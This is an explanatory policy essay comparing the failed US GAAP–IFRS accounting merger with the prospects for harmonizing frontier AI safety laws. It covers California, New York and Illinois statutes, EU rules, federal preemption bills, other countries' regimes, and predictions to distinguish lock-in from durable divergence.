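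Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours but left state laws in place and did not address audits. California and New York could accept those reports instead of requiring separate ones, but Illinois could not, so developers would still have to report to Illinois as well.

None of the three states appears to have used its clause by early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, and no federal law required comparable incident reports, so California had no obvious candidate to designate.

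The clauses don't cover other states or the EU. A developer that reports an incident to Illinois within 72 hours must still report it to California, and signing the EU's Code doesn't excuse it from any state's requirements. Complying with SB 53 wouldn't be enough in Europe either. A developer could offer its California framework as evidence of "alternative adequate means", but the Commission would judge it against the EU's own requirements.

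International standards have a limited role. The three states require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but following a standard doesn't count as complying with the law. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider international thresholds and align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the purposes of the state's law.

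Under the EU's *Article 55*, a developer that follows a European harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the duties the standard covers. An international standard would have this effect only after the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission accepted it. The EU can therefore use international standards while deciding for itself which ones to accept, much as it does with IFRS.

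Even without recognition, developers can reuse much of the same material in all three states. Each state lets them include the required facts about a new model in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish at release. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. One system card could satisfy all three states, although each would enforce its own law.

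### Federal attempts to override the states

The United States has no federal law that sets safety duties specifically for frontier developers, but federal politicians have tried to stop states from setting their own. In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, as the National Law Review reported. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome.

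An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, but an agency can do so only within powers Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026.

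Congress came closer to a common national rule in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

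Besides overriding state rules, the 269-page draft would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois will require one audit a year, and California and New York require none. For audits at least, a single federal rule could have been stricter than the state rules it would have replaced. But the override would have been temporary, so states could have started to diverge again when it ended.

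House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and labor unions and consumer advocates objected. Roll Call quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by the time Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thought the election could lead to a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto.

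The states have allowed less variation within their own borders. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where several leading developers are based, can't add its own. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Countries with other designs

China controls generative AI mainly through rules on services offered to the public. Since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Officials can therefore keep a service off the market, which no American state can do under its frontier law. The rules are largely about content and social stability. China's official guidance also discusses the risk of losing control of AI, but developers don't have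 to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the American states use. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the government. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

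Japan passed an AI law in 2025 to promote the technology and deal with its risks. Businesses are supposed to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance. The law has no fines for companies that ignore it.

The United Kingdom has no dedicated frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, usually by agreement with the developers. The institute can share its findings with a company but has no legal power to make the company delay a release.

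## Does the accounting case predict what will happen to frontier AI rules?

No published work appears to use the failed merger of US GAAP and IFRS to predict the future of frontier AI rules, so the comparison that follows is new. Some work comes close. *Financial Assurance*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), treats the SEC's recognition of FASB as a possible model for making AI companies accountable. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) was written for a project to develop "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". Both draw on the US system of financial reporting, not on the attempt to merge it with IFRS.

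Comparisons between AI and international institutions usually draw on fields other than accounting. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) contains case studies on civil aviation, particle physics, atomic energy, climate science and financial stability, but none on accounting standards. Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. The closest published comparison may be with privacy law. Science|Business' *EU/US divergence in data protection holds lessons for global regulation* reported that Dragoş Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, warned that AI rules must not repeat what had happened with data privacy.

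### How AI rules could lock in

The argument for lock-in is that companies may reuse the same compliance paperwork across countries. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing its first report under the EU's Code of Practice and choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere can also use. If one package costs less than several, companies will use it even in countries that never adopted the EU's rules. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects something similar in the United States, with many frontier developers likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

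Legislatures then copy a rule that companies already follow. Copying saves drafting time, and those companies have little reason to oppose it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lists this as one of four ways the EU's AI rules could enter other countries' laws. Foreign governments might also copy the rules because they admire them, or because the EU promotes them in international bodies or offers incentives such as better trade terms.

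Each new adopter makes the common rule harder to leave. Ramanna and Sletten concluded that the spread of IFRS reinforced itself, and they mention the QWERTY keyboard, economists' standard example of a design that can shut out better ones once everybody uses it. If legislators discover in 2030 that published safety frameworks do little to reduce risk, developers, auditors and dozens of governments may already have organized their work around them, and replacing the frameworks would disrupt all of these groups.

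This last step is weaker for AI than for accounting. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on a compliance package that several jurisdictions accept, plus $200,000 to file it in each one. One jurisdiction then leaves and demands its own package, which costs $3 million a year. The developer saves one $200,000 filing, so its costs rise by $2.8 million a year. The increase is the same whether three or 30 other jurisdictions still accept the common package.

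A company loses more by leaving IFRS when more companies use it, because its accounts become harder to compare with all of theirs. AI rules would have a similar effect only if investors, insurers or customers routinely compared developers' safety documents, or if auditors and regulators learned a lot from each other's cases. Either may happen, but there hasn't been enough time yet.

Companies' habits also explain less of the states' common text than the argument suggests. Governor Hochul agreed in December 2025 to align New York's law with California's, before either had taken effect. Developers already had voluntary frameworks, but they had not yet had to build anything around the wording of either law.

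### Do the conditions that kept the United States out of IFRS hold for AI?

Six conditions made it easier for the United States to keep its own accounting rules. The table shows how far each one holds for frontier AI.

| Condition | United States | European Union | China | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large home market | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mature rulebook | No | No | Partly | No |
| Domestic standard setter | Not yet | Partly | Yes, state agencies | Rarely |
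| Professionals invested in the rules | Few so far | Few so far | Unclear | Few |
| Distinct liability system | Yes | Partly | Probably matters less | Varies |
| Workable recognition | Little, and little need so far | Some flexibility | Little | Can rely on others' reports |

Market size is the part of the accounting case that applies best to frontier AI. Few developers would willingly give up the American market or the EU's 450 million consumers. Companies often offer separate products in China already, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, so a separate Chinese rulebook adds less to their costs.

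A small state has much less room to set its own requirements. If it demands a $3 million compliance package from a developer that earns $2 million there, the developer will probably leave. The state would do better to accept a report written for a larger regulator. Christoph expects reusable European paperwork to appeal most to countries that import AI, while countries with industrial ambitions may pay more for a domestic system that trains their own evaluators. Accounting showed a similar split. In one of Ramanna and Sletten's estimates, network benefits moved the smallest economies 46% of a step towards IFRS and the largest only 5%.

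Of the conditions in the accounting case, a mature rulebook is the one frontier AI most clearly lacks. American companies had used US GAAP for decades when the SEC considered replacing it, whereas California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. China's rules on public AI services date from 2023, but they deal mainly with content. The accounting case suggests that the United States could join a common AI standard much more cheaply today than it could have adopted IFRS in 2008, and that it could also rewrite its own rules alone at very little expense.

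No American body yet does for frontier AI what FASB does for accounting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* examines proposals for one modeled on FINRA, the private organization that supervises American brokers. The industry would pay for it, which creates a conflict of interest. The closest precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but critics still worry that the public governors' interests can shift over time.

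If Congress created a competent American body, the US would have a good domestic alternative to any international standard, which was another of its advantages in accounting. The EU has partly built its own alternative. Its AI Office oversees the Code of Practice, but the European standards bodies are writing mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than for general-purpose models.

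There are also few professionals whose careers depend on national AI rules. Christoph describes the supply of qualified evaluators as thin. Illinois's compulsory audits will create steady work for auditors from 2028, and whether those auditors defend national rules may depend on who licenses them. According to Dunne, the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would have had a federal center license the organizations that audit developers. A firm with an American license could lose business if the United States began accepting foreign audits. But a firm that checked the same developer for five governments would gain from a single method, much as the large accounting firms gained from IFRS in continental Europe.

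Lawsuits may cause American AI rules to diverge from Europe's. A developer that publishes a frank account of how its model could help an attacker gives evidence to anyone who later sues over an attack. Under the EU's Code, the full framework goes to the regulator, so candor is less risky. The same wording could therefore produce vaguer documents in the United States than in Europe. Gelter describes this as a general problem with borrowed laws, which can work quite differently in another legal system.

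Liability could also give the United States a reason to keep a separate system. Ball (2025) proposed that government-supervised private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from tort suits (civil claims for harm) when customers misuse their models. If Congress adopted this proposal, an American certificate would be very valuable to developers, and no foreign certificate could replace it. That would separate the American system from others more firmly than anything in the three state laws does.

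Whether governments recognize each other's rules has mattered less for AI so far than it did for accounting. The SEC had to accept IFRS or require conversion to US GAAP because a company cannot report one profit figure that satisfies two conflicting rules. But a company can usually comply with several frontier AI laws at once. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Differences between AI laws are therefore less of a burden than differences between accounting standards were, even without recognition, and this removes much of the pressure to merge them.

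This could change if the laws began to conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examinations of brokers have never uncovered anything valuable to national security in its own right. A test of how well an AI model can attack power grids might produce results that are. If one government demanded those results and another forbade the developer to send them abroad, the developer could not satisfy both by doing extra paperwork.

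Some officials and researchers are already aiming for coexistence. In a 2025 speech at the AI Standards Hub Global Summit, Jerry Sheehan said that the OECD wanted compatible legal frameworks rather than full harmonization. Christoph suggests that regulators agree on what an evaluation report must contain, such as the model version, the testers' access and their methods. A regulator in Tokyo could then read a report written for Brussels and apply its own threshold. This would be a weaker form of recognition than the SEC granted in 2007, because each regulator would accept the other's evidence but not its rules.

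The United States therefore has the market size and legal system to support separate AI rules, but it lacks the decades of investment in existing rules that made IFRS so expensive to adopt. The accounting case is better evidence that the country could keep separate AI rules than that it will choose to.

### The same few developers sell everywhere

Thousands of American companies would have paid to adopt IFRS and gained little, because their investors and operations were at home. Nearly every company that trains frontier models has customers in many countries, so the developers that would pay to switch to a common rule would also gain from it. Frontier AI therefore lacks one of the main sources of resistance to IFRS.

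These developers might also create a common standard without any agreement between governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's power to do this the Brussels effect. It can be de facto, when companies apply an EU rule to their products worldwide, or de jure, when other governments copy it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains the conditions. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate well and a preference for strict rules. Producers must also be unable to escape by moving their business elsewhere, which Bradford calls inelasticity. Finally, the product must be hard to divide into European and non-European versions. For each rule, a company will apply the EU's requirement everywhere if:

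cost of applying it outside the EU < cost of treating Europe separately

This gives different answers for different parts of the EU's rules, as some invented figures show.

| EU requirement | Cost of applying it outside the EU | Cost of treating Europe separately | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Almost nothing, since the weights are the same | $500 million to train a second model | Applied everywhere |
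| Write a detailed safety framework | $500,000 | $3 million for a second framework | Applied everywhere |
| Test for another month before release | $300 million in lost sales | Almost nothing, by releasing later in Europe | Applied only in Europe |

Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive kind of separation "early forking", in which a developer has to change something fundamental early on and then maintain two systems. Rules about training and security tend to require this, but a company can comply with release rules without forking, by offering the same model in some countries and not in others. The EU and the American states differ most over who can stop a release, and companies can confine this part of the EU's system to Europe more easily than any other.

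Evidence of a Brussels effect is only modest so far. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analyzed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the EU AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation saw this as a sign of the effect but called it "not yet broad-based".

The figure doesn't show that these companies apply the Act at home. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* separates three things that people call the Brussels effect: the law's own reach over foreign companies, copying by foreign legislatures, and voluntary adoption by companies. A Canadian company that sells AI in France has to follow the Act there whatever it does in Canada, so much of the 47% could come from the law's own reach. The analysis also covers companies in general, whose duties under the Act differ from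 those of frontier developers.

Crum doubts that AI rules will repeat the success of the GDPR, for three reasons. Privacy rules could build on established law, whereas nobody knows yet which AI rules work. Companies may want regulation because it helps customers trust their products, so they won't necessarily try to escape it. And the AI market may be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. Crum also finds the AI Act too procedural and open-ended to serve as a finished model for the world, and instead expects "experimentalist governance", in which separate jurisdictions try different rules, watch the results and borrow what works. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where their circumstances differ.

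The point about concentration is weak for frontier models, since only a few companies can afford to train them. The point about uncertainty is stronger, because a legislature has less reason to copy a rule exactly when nobody knows whether it prevents harm. American states have borrowed selectively, with Illinois taking California's definitions and adding an audit.

Politics has also made the de jure effect less likely in the largest countries. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China and all the EU's members supported. Crum thinks China became less interested in cooperating on regulation after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung had judged China more likely than the United States to copy the EU because it had borrowed from European laws before, though they expected it to leave out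 protections against the state's own use of AI. China did something similar with IFRS, taking most of the text and negotiating exceptions.

Siegmann and Anderljung also raised the possibility of a "California Effect", in which California's AI rules would influence federal ones. That forecast has held up well. Dunne describes the Great American AI Act as an attempt to turn the combined approach of California, New York and Illinois into a federal one.

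Dunne goes further and argues that American law is moving towards the EU's, because the federal draft and the AI Act both resemble product-safety laws. On this reading, the American draft is stricter, since it requires an independent assessment while the EU lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. But that EU rule is for high-risk systems. General-purpose models come under separate rules, as Dunne acknowledges, and the Code of Practice generally requires outside evaluators for the riskiest of them. The two systems may be converging, but this comparison is not good evidence that the American draft is stricter.

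Even a strong Brussels effect would not lock in the current rules. It would make other countries dependent on European decisions, but the EU could still make new ones. If developers everywhere follow the EU's rule because it is the strictest, their practice will change when the EU changes the rule. The EU has already amended the AI Act once. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in September 2026 that many of the issues most important to developers remained unclear, so companies have not been able to settle on a final way of complying.

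### Harm that crosses borders

Bad accounting rules mainly hurt people who invest in or lend to the companies that use them. Microsoft notes that someone in one country could misuse an AI system developed in another to cause harm in a third. If a developer in country A releases a model without adequate safeguards, a criminal in country B could use it to shut down hospitals in country C, whose laws never applied to the developer.

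Governments therefore have a stronger reason to care about each other's AI rules than about each other's accounting. That reason supports a common minimum rather than identical rules, because country C gains if country A becomes stricter, whether or not their rules match. Investors, by contrast, benefited from IFRS partly because everyone used the same method, even where another method would have been just as good.

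Cross-border harm can also make countries' rules diverge. After a serious attack, legislators would want to act within weeks and would probably not wait for other countries to agree. FASB and the IASB also acted quickly without waiting to agree in the financial crisis, despite their joint work program. Governments without such a program would find it harder to realign their rules afterwards.

### Short statutes and no joint standard setter

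Because AI statutes are short and new, legislators can change them before many people depend on the details. This makes lock-in less likely for now, but it favors neither convergence nor divergence. The effect will fade as regulators issue guidance, courts interpret the laws and auditors develop methods. If Gelter is right about doctrinal path dependence, each jurisdiction will then become attached to its own version, even if the versions started with the same words.

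Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the IASB. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science coordinates how institutes from nine countries and the EU test models, but it does not write laws for its members to adopt. PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards* describes research comparing general international risk-management standards with developers' own safety frameworks. The frameworks adapt quickly but vary widely, because each company wrote its own. The international standards are more orderly but were not designed for systems that can change between audits. The researchers recommend combining the two. Until somebody does, a government that wants to adopt a global standard for frontier AI has no complete text to use.

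The American states have shown that legislatures can copy each other's laws without a joint body. Keeping the copies alike may be harder, since no one has the job of keeping California's and New York's laws the same. FASB and the IASB had full-time staff, regular meetings and a formal commitment to each other, and their common standard on revenue still began to diverge within two years.

### Fifty legislatures and one Congress

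The SEC could have moved every American listed company to IFRS with one decision, whereas each state can pass its own AI law and Congress can override them all. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most had nothing to do with frontier models, but the count shows how often a shared set of rules could face a competing bill.

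The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national rulebook, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers AI laws of every kind, so we can infer very little from it about the cost of three similar laws on catastrophic risk.

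Congress has come closer to a national frontier law since the draft of June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as covering transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws.

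On July 23, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with colleagues from both parties, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covered. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text of the revised version had not appeared by the end of that month.

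Suppose the federal law requires an audit every two years. Under the revised version, Illinois could keep its annual audit and another state could demand one every six months. Developers would have a common minimum, but state rules could keep diverging above it. The July version would have prevented new differences and moved the country towards a single rulebook. Judging by the accounting case, a single national rulebook would probably not be a step towards global harmonization. American companies already shared US GAAP, which is partly why they had so little to gain from sharing IFRS with everyone else.

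The bill could still narrow the widest gap between American and European law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would let the federal government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify its order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day. If Congress passes this part, the United States and the EU could both stop a dangerous release while still disagreeing about when to do so.

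### What one failed merger can't show

The accounting merger is a useful case because it failed despite strong support, but choosing a case because it failed biases the sample. American, European and Japanese drug regulators have agreed on many common guidelines for testing medicines since 1990, and someone who studied only failures would miss such agreements and find that large jurisdictions resist common rules. We cannot infer from one failed merger how often harmonization fails, or which of the six conditions mattered most, because in the United States all six occurred together.

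Outcomes vary even within the accounting case. More than 140 jurisdictions require IFRS, and anyone who looked only at those would conclude that a common standard is almost irresistible. The GDPR's results are mixed in a different way. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and many multinationals applied its standards worldwide. But the US government later came to see the EU as a hostile regulator of American companies. Neither case supports a confident percentage forecast for AI rules, though both help show what to look for.

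### Predictions that would separate lock-in from durable divergence

To distinguish lock-in from durable divergence, we need cases in which a large jurisdiction wants different rules from the shared ones. Under lock-in, it would give up because leaving would be too difficult, while under durable divergence it would go ahead despite the difficulty. Similar laws alone are not evidence of lock-in, since governments could have agreed with each other anyway. A developer could also publish one framework worldwide because a single document is convenient. Small countries copying large ones wouldn't settle the question either, because the accounting case leads us to expect that with or without lock-in.

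| Event to watch | Lock-in predicts | Durable divergence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois begins compulsory audits in 2028 | By the end of 2030, California and New York require them too, or Illinois drops them to match the others | Illinois still requires audits and at least one of the other two does not |
| A large jurisdiction decides its framework rules don't work | It keeps them, and officials cite the cost of leaving the common text | It replaces them, and developers write a separate document for it |
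| The EU repeals a duty that no other law contains | Developers and auditors keep following it worldwide | Developers drop it within a year or two |
| An AI system causes a major disaster | Governments keep the common text or change it together | Large jurisdictions pass different remedies, and the differences remain three years later |
| Congress sets a federal minimum | Almost no state goes beyond it | Several states add duties of their own |

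The accounting case favors the right-hand column for the United States and the EU, and that outcome is even more likely because developers can easily comply with several AI laws at once. The best reason to doubt it is the small number of developers, since a few companies acting together could punish departures by withholding their models. But they would have to withhold them from a market as large as California or the EU, and keep doing so while competitors took their customers.
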